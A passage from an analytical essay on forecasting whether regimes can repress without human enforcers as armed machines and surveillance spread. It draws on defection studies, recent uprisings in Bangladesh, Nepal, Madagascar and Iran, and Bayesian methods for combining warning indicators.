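South Sudan is a clear case of fiscal crisis. After a pipeline that carried much of its oil ruptured in early 2024, soldiers and civil servants went unpaid for months, and the government had no machines to replace the soldiers. Cutting military pay or benefits can be dangerous even in a fiscal crisis. Ghana's prime minister, Kofi Busia, reduced officers' benefits during an economic crisis, and in January 1972 Colonel Ignatius Acheampong overthrew him, citing the loss of the army's few amenities as a grievance.

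Sanctions may cut a state's revenue while enriching the forces that control ports and borders, because smuggling becomes more profitable. Official pay could then fall while total rewards rise, so a forecaster needs to look at business holdings as well as salaries.

In October 2025 China's Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the other vice-chairman. These cases show that individual generals had lost their immunity, but the officers who replace them may be just as necessary to the regime. Abolishing the posts, or leaving them empty for years while other officers lost the same privileges, would be better evidence that the regime needed fewer commanders.

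Causes can also overlap, since a ruler who already wants to cut the security forces' pay and privileges may wait for a budget crisis to use as an excuse. The best test is whether the ruler restores them once the budget recovers, but that may take several years to become clear.

### Why cuts would come late

A ruler has little reason to cut patronage before the machines are proven. Suppose patronage costs 5 units a year and the ruler values staying in power at 500. Ending it is worthwhile only if doing so raises the annual chance of losing power by less than one percentage point. A ruler could hardly be that confident in machines that had never been used against an uprising, so the cut would probably come well after the machines were ready, if it came at all.

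This delay makes patronage a lagging indicator, so steady pay doesn't show that a regime still needs its enforcers. Even an early cut is hard to interpret. If 15 per cent of regimes that were becoming able to do without enforcers cut their relative pay before reaching that point, and 15 per cent of other regimes made similar cuts because they were short of money, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a cut would not help distinguish the two groups.

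#### Enforcers may act first

Enforcers who expect machines to replace them have reason to attempt a coup early, because the ruler will need them less over time and a coup will become harder. The ruler could promise to look after them, but nothing would force the ruler to keep that promise once they could no longer threaten the ruler.

Acemoglu and colleagues analysed a similar problem in new democracies. A democratic government that inherits an army of repression will disband it as soon as it can, and the soldiers know this. Only the pay they receive now can keep them loyal, so the lowest wage that prevents a coup becomes:

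*w* = *β* / (1 − *β*) × *γ* × (*R* − *a*).

With the earlier figures and a 10 per cent chance of a successful coup, keeping the soldiers loyal costs 7.2. It would cost about 2.5 if the elite were going to keep employing them. If the chance of success is above about 14 per cent, the government cannot raise enough money to prevent an attempt.

If the result holds for automation, a ruler who openly plans to replace soldiers may have to pay them more in the meantime. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers replaced by machines would become civilians under a dictatorship. If they expected to be worse off there than in a democracy, they would demand even more pay. To get it, they would have to recognise the danger and act together, which is harder if automation is gradual.

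Acemoglu and colleagues also found that a foreign threat can ease the problem, because it makes a ruler's promise not to disband the army more believable. A ruler with dangerous neighbours could reassure soldiers that they would still have work after machines took over riot control. Riot police could not be reassured in this way because they don't defend the country against foreign threats, although they are usually less able to stage a coup.

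In the Ottoman Empire, one attempt to replace the old enforcers failed and another succeeded, though the replacements were new soldiers rather than machines. Sultan Selim III built a modern army outside the control of the Janissaries, the old infantry corps, and in 1807 they and their allies revolted and overthrew him. A later sultan, Mahmud II, spent years placing loyal men in command of the Janissaries and strengthening the artillery. When he announced new infantry units in 1826, the Janissaries rebelled again, and his artillery destroyed them in their barracks.

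A careful ruler would therefore keep paying the security forces while quietly automating their work. The government might describe the machines as protection for officers, buy them first for the borders, and let the force shrink through retirement. Outsiders would see steady or rising pay and growing purchases of machines, as they would if the machines were only making enforcers more effective.

A government could worsen the terms for new recruits before it cuts pay or benefits for serving enforcers, because people who have not yet joined cannot stage a coup. It might end guaranteed housing for recruits, replace careers with short contracts or offer smaller pensions. Many governments make similar changes to save money, so the changes would be informative mainly if they applied to riot units but not to teachers and tax officials.

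### Rewards for technical staff

Rewards for technical staff should change earlier still. A regime has to hire drone pilots, network engineers and repair crews before it can rely on its machines, and keep them through years of training and trials. It also has reason to pay for their loyalty, because a few of them may be able to halt the whole fleet. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, they could have more power to harm the ruler than the same number of riot police. Some of the patronage that enforcers lost might go to technicians.

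Pay alone is an ambiguous sign, because civilian companies also compete for engineers. If an interior ministry gives its programmers a 40 per cent rise in a year when private software salaries rise by the same amount, it is only keeping up with the market. War also increases demand for technical staff. Russia announced a separate branch for drone forces in 2025 and looked for recruits in universities, but it needed pilots for Ukraine regardless of its plans for policing at home.

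Privileges meant to secure the technicians' loyalty are more revealing than salaries meant to attract skilled people. A ruler worried about their loyalty might give their families homes in guarded compounds, recruit them from a favoured region or group, forbid them to travel, or move their unit into the presidential guard. Job advertisements, housing contracts and published pay scales could reveal some of this years before any cut in the rewards of ordinary enforcers. The strongest sign of this kind would be a widening gap within the same internal security force. For example, an interior ministry might give its drone crews housing and early promotion but freeze the pay of its riot police in a year when it could afford to reward both.

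## Whether refusal by enforcers still decides crises

A mass uprising directly tests whether a regime depends on human enforcers, because observers can see whether the enforcers obey, whether capable machines are available, and whether the regime survives.

| What happens in the uprising | If the regime survives | If the regime falls |
|---|---|---|
| Most enforcers obey | People may have been enough, so the result reveals little about machines | Force was not enough, whoever applied it |
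| Most refuse, and the regime has few capable machines | Foreign troops, concessions or exhaustion among the protesters may explain it | This is the usual historical pattern |
| Most refuse, and the regime has many capable machines | This is the strongest evidence of dispensability | The regime probably still needed its enforcers |

If a regime survived widespread refusal by its enforcers, that would be strong evidence that it no longer needed them, because surviving without them is close to what not needing them means. A forecaster would still have to check that machines carried out the repression, since a regime can also replace disobedient soldiers with foreign ones.

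The evidence would come late, and even during an uprising outsiders might struggle to find out who had obeyed orders. During Iran's protests of January 2026, outgoing phone calls resumed only on 13 January, after the protests had shrunk dramatically, according to the *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026).

### Defections in past uprisings

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compiled 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They counted a defection only when the security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, not when individual soldiers deserted. In 94 nonviolent campaigns, defection multiplied the odds of success rather than failure by about 46, controlling for regime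 violence, foreign support, sanctions and other factors. In violent campaigns it had no statistically significant effect.

The article describes defection by security forces as making success 46 times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. Security forces defected in only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Successes without defection made up about a quarter of all nonviolent campaigns, so defection cannot have raised the probability of success much more than fourfold, which is still a very large effect. But many movements won while the security forces stayed obedient, for instance because officials or other civilians abandoned the ruler. Replacing soldiers with machines would not prevent civilians from doing so.

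*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) covers a narrower set of cases, 40 "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014. In each, a mostly peaceful movement demanded that an autocrat step down, the police could not contain it, and the autocrat's survival came to depend on the army.

| The army's response | Cases | Leader gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed in its barracks or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 |
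| It staged a coup | 6 | 6 |
| It used large-scale violence against the protesters | 19 | 12 |

Two leaders, Ramiz Alia in Albania and Didier Ratsiraka in Madagascar, lasted more than a year after the army shifted its loyalty. Both made concessions, and both left office after the opposition won elections. So no leader in the 21 cases of defection crushed the uprising after the army refused. The chance of doing so without capable machines is probably below 3/21, or 14 per cent, by the rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened.

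This gives a rough idea of how much one such survival should move a forecast. If a regime that no longer needed its enforcers would survive 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be at least 6, the same as for the armed robots in the earlier example. Evidence that machines had cleared the streets would move the forecast much further than survival alone.

Obedient soldiers did not guarantee a leader's survival either, since 12 of the 19 leaders whose armies attacked protesters still fell within a year. Poland's army and police bloodily suppressed a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, but the country's leader, Władysław Gomułka, was then removed by his Politburo colleagues. An army of machines would not have prevented that, but it might have helped Marcos Pérez Jiménez of Venezuela, who fled in 1958 after some of his forces cracked down on an uprising and others mutinied.

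#### Whether refusal is a cause or a consequence

Enforcers may refuse because the regime is already falling. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign in its peak year, so their data do not show whether defection came before or after the regime began to collapse. They also warn that their design cannot establish causality. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, draws on earlier research to argue that soldiers prefer not to fight on the losing side, and that defections surge once soldiers expect the opposition to win.

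Dworschak tested part of this idea by looking at whether a state gives its forces distinct jobs, such as fighting wars or controlling unrest, and trains each force for its job. A specialised force should be better at handling an uprising, so its members have less reason to expect defeat. According to a summary in Peace Science Digest, moving from minimal to moderate specialisation in an average country cut the likelihood of defection from 76 to 14 per cent.

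Machines can change the outcome of a crisis well before they make enforcers unnecessary. If enforcers see armed drones overhead and conclude that the regime will win, they may obey, and the regime may survive even though the drones could not have saved it alone.

The historical data also have gaps. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (2023), Dworschak argues that researchers probably overlook many peaceful campaigns that failed early. Adding one such campaign to the original sample was enough, on average, to overturn the finding that nonviolent methods work better than violent ones. That test did not concern defections, but the gap matters here too because researchers could easily miss a small uprising in which some units refused orders and the regime survived.

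Findings on defection also depend on how it is defined. Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant link between nonviolent methods and defection. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, count troops who stand by without following orders to repress as defectors, and report that nonviolent tactics are much more likely to lead to defection. Soldiers who stand by may damage a ruler nearly as much as soldiers who change sides.

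It is hard to predict which soldiers will refuse. In *Divided loyalty*, Margulies and Johnson (2025) examined more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries from 1997 to 2015. They expected conscripts to be less violent towards protesters because they come from the wider population, but found no evidence of this. Governments with conscription were also more likely to deploy soldiers against protests. Few of those protests can have threatened a government's survival, so conscripts might behave differently in an uprising. But the result weakens the assumption that a ruler has to replace conscripts with machines before ordering a crackdown.

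### Four recent crises

Governments fell in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar after important parts of their armies stood aside or changed sides. Iran's regime survived an uprising in which its forces largely obeyed.

| Crisis | Who used force | Who refused or stood aside | Machines and digital controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, July–August 2024 | Police, paramilitaries, armed party supporters and some soldiers | Most of the army and border guards on the last day | Crewed helicopters, surveillance, internet shutdowns |
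| Nepal, September 2025 | Mainly police | The army, though perhaps without disobeying an order | A ban on social media |
| Madagascar, September–October 2025 | Mainly gendarmes | An army support unit, then other forces | No known significant role |
| Iran, December 2025–January 2026 | Revolutionary Guards, Basij militia, police and plain-clothes agents | A few people, according to unverified reports | Camera drones, surveillance, an internet shutdown |

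#### Bangladesh

A court ruling on job quotas set off student protests that grew into an uprising against Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for 15 years. The most detailed account is *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), for which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed more than 230 victims and witnesses and 36 officials. Hasina's government first relied on armed party supporters and the police. From 19 July the police, the border guards and the elite Rapid Action Battalion fired indiscriminately at protesters. The government deployed the army the next day.

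Surveillance helped the security forces carry out mass arrests in late July, and the protests ebbed. The Rapid Action Battalion, the police and reportedly the army's aviation unit also flew helicopters that frightened people, according to The Financial Express' *Security forces used helicopters to scare protesters, says UN report*. But the helicopters needed crews, and neither they nor the surveillance stopped the protests from growing again in early August.

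On 3 August 2024, according to witnesses, junior officers told Bangladesh's army chief that they did not want to shoot protesters. Two days later, crowds marched on the capital, Dhaka. The government's plan called for the army, border guards and police to stop them, by force if necessary. Police shot and killed many marchers, but the soldiers and border guards largely let them through, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India. OHCHR estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died during the protests.

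In Bangladesh, the army's refusal decided the outcome, although those who refused may not have been a majority of all enforcers. The police kept shooting despite heavy losses. They reported 44 officers killed between 1 July and 15 August, according to UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025). But they could not keep the crowds out without the army.

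The soldiers had earlier done more than shoot. OHCHR found that they had also protected the police from counterattack, which let officers use lethal force without fear. Armed machines might provide that protection before they can stop a march on their own, so forecasters should ask what each unit was doing before it stood aside.

The officers' reluctance probably came partly from the government's weakness. By early August it was losing control of the country, and hundreds of people had died. But the army still had the means to resist the march, so its decision not to was more than a reaction to a government that had already fallen.

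#### Nepal

In early September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. On 8 September young people who were already angry about corruption protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and police shot and killed 19 of them. The next day crowds burned parliament and other government buildings, and the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army took charge of security that night.

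The case is hard to classify. The police obeyed orders on the first day, but crowds overwhelmed them on the second. Soldiers helped evacuate ministers but did not fight to keep Oli in office. It is unclear whether they refused an order or never received one, though Nepali media reported that the army chief had advised Oli to resign. The ban on social media helped provoke the unrest, and the government had no armed machines available to back up the police. Oli also led an elected government, so his fall is only indirect evidence about autocracies.

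#### Madagascar

Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025, and gendarmes (military police) used force against them. On 11 October an army unit called CAPSAT joined the protesters in the capital, after declaring that it would "refuse orders to shoot", according to AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025). DW's *Madagascar* (2025) reported that CAPSAT also urged other units to refuse. On 12 October CAPSAT claimed control of the whole military. By 14 October President Andry Rajoelina had fled, and CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the army had taken power, according to AFP's *The Madagascar colonel who sent the president fleeing and took power* (2025).

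CAPSAT consists of administrative and technical officers, so the refusal that brought down President Rajoelina began among support staff. A ruler who had checked the loyalty of only the riot police and palace guards would have missed it. Drone technicians might have less influence than CAPSAT, which had weapons and had already helped bring Rajoelina to power in a 2009 mutiny. CAPSAT's members could also walk out and join the crowd, which would be harder for technicians working under guard.

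The timing suggests that refusal was a cause of President Rajoelina's fall as well as a sign of it. CAPSAT acted while he was still in office and the gendarmes were still using force. Other units may have followed because they now expected him to lose.

#### Iran

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025 over inflation and the falling currency. *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (2026), from FDD's Long War Journal, counted at least 574 protest locations in 185 cities by 12 January. FDD is a Washington think tank that campaigns against the Iranian government, but other accounts also describe nationwide protests.

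On 8 and 9 January, Iranian security forces carried out massacres that raised the death toll into the thousands. Kiani's *Iran* (2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, cites protesters who said that the forces in Tehran had at first concentrated on dispersing crowds rather than attacking them, which an observer might have taken for reluctance to obey. Amnesty International identified the perpetrators of the massacres as the Revolutionary Guards, including battalions of their Basij militia, as well as police and plain-clothes agents. They fired rifles and shotguns from streets and rooftops. Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* (2026) also reported attacks with mounted machine guns.

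Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed* describes a police video in which drones hover outside apartment windows to locate residents chanting slogans. Security forces then put warning stickers on doors and arrested some of the residents. The police circulated the video, probably to frighten others, so it is poor evidence of how often they used this method. The authorities also cut internet access and jammed satellite connections.

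Arrests continued for weeks and still required many agents. Agents arrived in about half a dozen cars to take two sisters from their home at two in the morning, according to an Associated Press account in Ynet's *Iran’s crackdown continues*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran: tsunami of arbitrary arrests, enforced disappearances* (2026) put the number of reported arrests in the tens of thousands.

There is only weak evidence of refusal. Vilches Arguello's *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat* relays a report from Israel's Channel 12 that hundreds of junior and mid-level officers had left the Guards and the Basij. Even if that is true, 500 people would be only 0.4 per cent of a Guards force of 125,000, and a smaller share if the Basij were included. *Reactions to the 2025–2026 Iranian protests*, an encyclopedia article, cites several reports that Iran sentenced a member of its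 armed forces to death for refusing to fire on civilians. Such a harsh punishment would suggest that the regime still cared a great deal about obedience.

The regime may even have used people whose loyalty it had reason to doubt. A former detainee of the Guards told Alavi (*From call-up to cleanup*, 2026) that he won his release by promising to cooperate, then took part in the Tehran crackdown. Nobody has verified his account, but a regime with enough machines would have little reason to recruit former detainees.

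The uprising ended because enough armed people obeyed and killed on a scale that drove the crowds from the streets. The *IRN Country Bulletin* gives estimates of roughly 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January, and notes only one recorded protest between 14 and 28 January. Refusal never became widespread, so it did not decide the crisis. Iran also had far more surveillance than the other three countries, so we cannot use these cases to separate the effect of surveillance from that of loyal troops.

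### Signs that would come before a full test

A regime that is becoming less dependent on its enforcers might change how it prepares for unrest before most enforcers refuse orders. As of December 2026, there was no clear public evidence of any of the following changes.

**Fewer enforcers at comparable protests.** If police send 8,000 officers to a march of 50,000 people in the capital, and two years later close the same streets to a march of the same size with 3,000 officers and armed machines, the machines have probably replaced some officers. The comparison works only if the marchers are equally determined and the police are not keeping another 5,000 officers out of sight. Recent deployments suggest that governments still rely on human enforcers. Almost 2,000 officers were on duty when gas drones flew over Tirana, and Iran mobilised Basij units within hours, according to Gulf News.

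**Rulers stop bringing in outsiders.** Rulers often bring in units from elsewhere because local ones may know people in the crowd. In 1989 China's leaders brought troops to Beijing from several regions, and one commander, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters. If a regime that had always used outsiders stopped while still facing large protests, it might now be relying on machines, or it might have come to trust its local forces. However, Iran reportedly used foreign militias in 2026, and Haiti hired foreigners to help run its drones.

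Many governments plan for police strikes, usually by arranging to send soldiers. If an interior ministry practised holding a city centre with machines and a few operators, on the assumption that both police and soldiers had refused, that would be a much stronger indicator. Such an exercise would probably be secret, because officers who heard about it would learn that their superiors expected them to refuse.

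**Machines held in reserve.** A ruler might keep armed machines away from ordinary protests, under the control of a trusted unit, and use them only if other forces refused. Outsiders could mistake them for unused equipment, but regular drills, stocks of ammunition and a location near the ruler's residence would be reasons to suspect a reserve. Rulers have long held back loyal human units for the same purpose, so a machine reserve would be stronger evidence that repression no longer needs human enforcers if very few people were needed to run it.

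### Why the test may never come

Major nonviolent uprisings in dictatorships are rare. They began in 3.8 per cent of years in data from 1946 to 2010 (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022, *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*). At that rate, a regime has about a 32 per cent chance of facing at least one in a decade. Nearly 60 per cent of the regimes in the data never faced one.

Forces that seem certain to obey make uprisings rarer still. Chin and colleagues measured how far each dictator personally controlled the security forces, for example by promoting loyal officers or creating his own paramilitary force. A one-standard-deviation increase in this control lowered the yearly risk of an uprising by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When uprisings did occur, dictators with more control repressed them more harshly. Chin and colleagues argue that people stay at home when they expect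 the security forces to shoot, and when they expect others to stay at home too.

Their study does not cover machines, but machines that reliably obeyed could discourage protest for the same reason. If they lowered the yearly risk of an uprising from 3.8 to 2.1 per cent, the chance of one within a decade would fall from 32 to 19 per cent. Surveillance that stops protests from forming would reduce that chance further. If an uprising did occur, it would show whether the regime could do without human enforcers only if most of them refused orders.

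Enforcers who expect machines to take their place may decide that refusal is pointless. Let *q* be the chance that the regime falls if a unit refuses, *B* what its members gain if the regime falls, and *C* what they suffer if it survives. If they consider only their own interests, they refuse when

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

Suppose soldiers expect the punishment for refusing, if the regime survives, to be three times as bad as the reward would be good if it falls. They then refuse only if they think the regime has more than a 75 per cent chance of falling. If new machines lower that chance from 80 to 60 per cent, they obey, even though the regime would probably still have fallen without their support. An outside observer would see a loyal force and a surviving regime, and could not tell whether the machines had mattered. These odds would have less effect on soldiers who refuse on principle,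 as the junior officers in Bangladesh may have done.

The uprisings that do occur could therefore be misleading. If people rise up mainly where they think soldiers may refuse and machines are weak, refusal will keep toppling governments in the cases researchers can study, while regimes that no longer need their enforcers may face no uprisings. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino et al., 2026) offers new data that could help establish how often forces have refused in the past, but the data cannot remove this bias because they cover only campaigns that took place.

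Police strikes over pay let forecasters partly test whether machines can replace human enforcers without waiting for an uprising, because machines that deter protesters may not deter officers from striking. In February 2017, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo stopped patrolling. More than 100 people died in the violence that followed, and the government had to send in soldiers. If a similar strike happened in a country with many police machines, and order held without soldiers, it would show that machines could replace officers in routine work, though not that they could defeat an uprising.

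## Which indicators would warn early and how to combine them

The table ranks eight indicators by how useful each would be as advance warning that a regime is ceasing to need its enforcers. Likelihood ratios are labelled low if they are below 2, medium from 2 to 8, and high above 8. The ranking is a reasoned judgement, because no known regime has stopped needing enforcers. Data bear directly on only two rows: Chinese police hiring after purchases of facial recognition, and what happened to rulers whose armies refused to act.

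| Indicator, most useful first | Lead time | Likelihood ratio | Observability | Ease of concealment | Commonest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer people needed in contested operations | Months to two years | High | Low to medium | Moderate | A weaker crowd, or reserves out of sight |
| 2. Repeat orders and maintenance contracts for armed machines | One to four years | Medium | Medium | Moderate | Machines that protect officers without replacing them |
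| 3. Permissive rules and command changes | Days to several years | Low, or medium if a rule ends human approval of force at home | High in open states, low elsewhere | Easy where courts and the press are weak | Officer safety, loose drafting or coup-proofing |
| 4. Armed use against crowds | One to five years | Low to medium | High | Hard | Extra reach for a large police force |
| 5. Shift from patrol to desk staff | Several years | Low | Medium | Moderate | More data to analyse |
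| 6. Headcount falls | Little or none | Low | Medium | Easy | Too few recruits, or a reorganisation |
| 7. Patronage cuts | Usually none | Low | Medium | Moderate | A shortage of money |
| 8. Survival after refusal | None | High | High for survival, low for who refused | Hard | Foreign troops, concessions or exhausted protesters |

Survival after refusal comes last because it would confirm that repression no longer needs human enforcers, too late to serve as a warning. It is also so rare that forecasters will almost never see it, which makes it of little use to them even though it is a strong sign. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a measure called value of information that accounts for rarity. They asked eight skilled forecasters how far various events would shift their forecasts of human extinction from AI, and weighted each shift by how likely the event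 was.

A simple version of the measure is the average size of the change in the forecast, in percentage points. In the earlier example, a forecaster has an 11 per cent chance of seeing armed robots with the riot police. The forecast rises from 2 to 10.9 per cent if they appear and falls to 0.9 per cent if they don't, so on average it moves by about 2 points. A sign that appears in 5 per cent of regimes on the path to dispensability and 0.1 per cent of others has a likelihood ratio of 50 and would raise the forecast to about 50 per cent. But only two regimes in 1,000 would show it, so the average movement is about 0.2 points, a tenth as much.

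Permissive rules rank lower than they otherwise would because so many have mundane origins. North Dakota's drone law made it the first American state to legalise armed police drones, according to NHPR's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015), but the original bill was meant to ban all weapons on them. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union later told the North Dakota Legislature that the bill had not mentioned less-lethal weapons. A forecaster who counted the law as a step towards automated policing would have been wrong, because it began as an attempt to prevent that.

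### Whether early signs have to be weak

In most of the table, earlier signs are weaker evidence, because many states take the same first steps. A police force that wants to protect its officers, a ministry that is short of recruits and a ruler who hopes to do without riot police may all buy the same robot. Their behaviour differs only later, when that ruler starts sending fewer officers to protests. By then the machines work and there is less anyone can do. A foreign government can block the first order by refusing an export licence, but has much less leverage over a regime that already has trained crews and spare parts.

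Military history suggests this pattern has exceptions. American officials long assumed that evidence of an attack would become clearer as the attack approached. Grabo's *Strategic Warning* argued that the reverse is often true. Large troop movements and supply build-ups start weeks or months ahead, and an attacker can almost never hide them completely. The last preparations, such as staff conferences and the final order, involve little that outsiders can see. US intelligence was most certain that Soviet forces were ready to invade Czechoslovakia in early August 1968, when the main deployments were nearly complete. It then emphasized the danger less because Moscow had reached a political agreement with the Czechoslovak government, and the invasion on 20 August came as a surprise.

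Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives a statistical reason why late evidence can be weak. Suppose a large state has threatened its neighbour for months and then moves troops to the border. Analysts who doubt that it will invade have by now concluded that it is applying extreme pressure. The troop movement fits that explanation almost as well as it fits an invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Similarly, if a regime has used armed robots to intimidate protesters for five years, another display of robots is poor evidence that it could manage without its police.

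For a machine force, the equivalent of a supply build-up is acquiring the spare parts, ammunition, charging depots and trained crews that keep the machines working. This takes years and usually leaves contracts behind. The last steps towards making human enforcers dispensable could be almost invisible, since a software update might remove the need for human approval and a single command might move control to the ruler's office. Repeat purchases are therefore the best exception to the pattern, provided an internal security force is buying armed machines.

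Two rarer signs from earlier sections could also be early and informative: the repeal of a rule requiring human approval of force against the country's own people, and an exercise that assumes police and soldiers have refused orders. A regime could do either years before an uprising, but it could also keep both secret, so the lack of public evidence for them is little reassurance.

According to Grabo, analysts have a good chance of recognising that an enemy is preparing to attack, a worse chance of judging when the preparations will be complete, and the worst chance of predicting the date. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with planned start dates, of which about 44 per cent started late and 5 per cent started early. Forecasters should therefore trust a judgement that a regime is building the capacity to do without enforcers more than any estimate of the year it will succeed.

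### Combining signs that share a cause

Likelihood ratios multiply only if the signs are independent given the outcome. That is, seeing one sign must not change the chance of seeing another, either among regimes on the path or among the others.

Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent prior probability of being on the path. It stations armed robots with its riot police, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 6, and then signs a maintenance contract for armed machines. Such contracts appear in 66 per cent of regimes on the path and 22 per cent of others, a ratio of 3. If the two signs were independent, the odds would be 1/49 × 6 × 3, or 18 to 49, and the probability about 27 per cent.

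But both signs reflect one purchase, because most forces that buy robots also pay to maintain them. Suppose that among regimes that already have the robots, 96 per cent of those on the path and 80 per cent of the others sign a maintenance contract. The contract then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which brings them to 7.2 to 49, a probability of about 13 per cent. Of 1,000 regimes, 12 on the path and 98 others have the robots. About 11.5 and 78 of these also sign the contract, so the proportion hardly changes.

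The order in which the signs appear doesn't affect the result. If the contract were discovered first, it would get its full ratio of 3, but the ratio for the robots would then be 2.4 instead of 6.

The CIA dealt with the problem of overlapping indicators when it tested Bayesian methods in the 1960s and 1970s. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes an exercise in which six analysts listed events that bore on whether the Soviet Union would attack China in September 1969. If one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions and another listed a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials, the master list included only one of them, because they were the same event. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, reports that analysts in a later project on the Middle East had to rate only one of any items they thought overlapped. A forecaster of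 repression could group signs in the same way. If an order, a trial, a parade and a maintenance contract all involve the same robots, the strongest sign should count in full and the others should add little.

Some signs are stronger evidence together than their separate ratios indicate. Falling recruitment of riot police might have a ratio of 1, and rising purchases of armed machines a ratio of 1.5. But states short of money usually cut both, so falling recruitment alongside rising purchases is unusual among regimes that are not replacing people. If the combination appeared in 24 per cent of regimes that are replacing people and 6 per cent of others, its ratio would be 4.

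Missing evidence also counts, although news reports favour events over non-events. To correct for this, Schweitzer asked analysts how likely they were, under each hypothesis, to see only the events on the list. If a regime bought armed robots three years ago and has ordered no spare parts since, the missing orders should lower the forecast. Schweitzer also warned against assigning any sign zero probability under a hypothesis, because if that sign appeared, the hypothesis's probability would fall to zero and no later evidence could raise it.

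Evidence also becomes less reliable with age. Zlotnick notes that a government's statement about its present policy is a poor guide to its policy some months later. To address this, Schweitzer's team dropped old ratings and recalculated from a fixed span of recent evidence. Evidence about what a regime owns should stay reliable longer than evidence about what it intends, but it also goes out of date, since robots eventually stop working without maintenance.

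Some evidence also affects the outcome it helps predict. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if missiles were on the way, but he hoped the warnings would keep them out. A bill to ban armed police drones, such as Guariglia wants, raises the same problem. Legislators are more likely to propose a ban where police want such drones, but passing it makes their use less likely. For such cases, Zlotnick suggests that the analyst assume even odds before the event, directly estimate what the odds would be after it, and use the result as the likelihood ratio.

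The evidence for these methods is encouraging but limited. Fisk's six analysts began with estimates of the probability of war that ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Each week they updated these estimates in two ways, by intuition and by calculation from their ratings of individual events. No war came, and for five analysts the calculated probability was always lower than the intuitive one. But for the sixth it was always higher, and a single case without a war cannot show whether the method would have predicted a real one. Schweitzer's project likewise successfully predicted only non-events.

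Keeping records had a clearer benefit. The records showed, for example, that one of Fisk's analysts considered the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing irrelevant, while another considered it a strong sign that there would be no war. Forecasters who disagree about a regime could use such a record to find out whether they disagree about the robots, the contracts or the prior probability.

### What existing indices measure

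Several projects try to track how AI shifts power, but they pay little attention to soldiers and police. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index but has no measurements yet. The index would describe one actor's power over another by its resources, its means of using them, which actions it can influence and how far, and what each side loses through compliance or influence. One of the paper's diagrams includes what an actor loses by refusing, which is close to what a forecaster of repression needs. But the index's four groups of actors are academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It treats government as a single actor, so it would not capture a soldier disobeying a minister.

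Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* proposes an index of how much the people affected by AI can shape its goals, data, safeguards and use. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects measures of AI's role in economic, cultural and social systems. It draws on the idea of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced that idea, suggested tracking the role of AI in "security apparatuses" but did not specify what to count.

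*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, comes closer to the subject. It uses the term "human redundancy" to describe how people could lose the influence that comes from governments needing them as workers and soldiers. It also describes a leader who no longer needs a ruling coalition. The framework explains how power could become entrenched but does not include indicators.

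McCaslin and colleagues wrote a forecasting question that would resolve positively if, by 2030, AI systems in some country met one of several thresholds, such as restricting the movement of more than 3 per cent of residents for at least three months. The question ranked second for value of information among those they compared. But a state could meet the movement threshold by using software to cancel travel passes and thousands of police to stop people at stations, so a positive result would not show that the state needed fewer enforcers.

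A watch list limited to dictatorships could miss a democracy that is building the means for a future ruler to repress without human enforcers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different regimes and finds that the features that enable authoritarianism, such as overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight, do not depend on regime type or on highly accurate technology.

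If these indices were extended to measure how much a state still needs human enforcers, they would have to avoid simple averages. A state might score 90 out of 100 for surveillance and zero for clearing crowds with machines. Its average would be 45, but it would not be nearly halfway to doing without enforcers, because it would still need people to clear crowds, however good its cameras were. Scoring each necessary task separately and paying attention to the lowest score would be less misleading.

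### Five forecasting questions

Exact wording matters because experts can interpret the same question differently without noticing. In an early American experiment, described in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner asked five judges to rate how strongly 28 warning signs pointed to each of seven kinds of hostile action, such as limited war. Some of the judges' disagreements came from reading the terms differently and shrank once they had clarified the terms.

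The following questions cover five of the indicators in the table.

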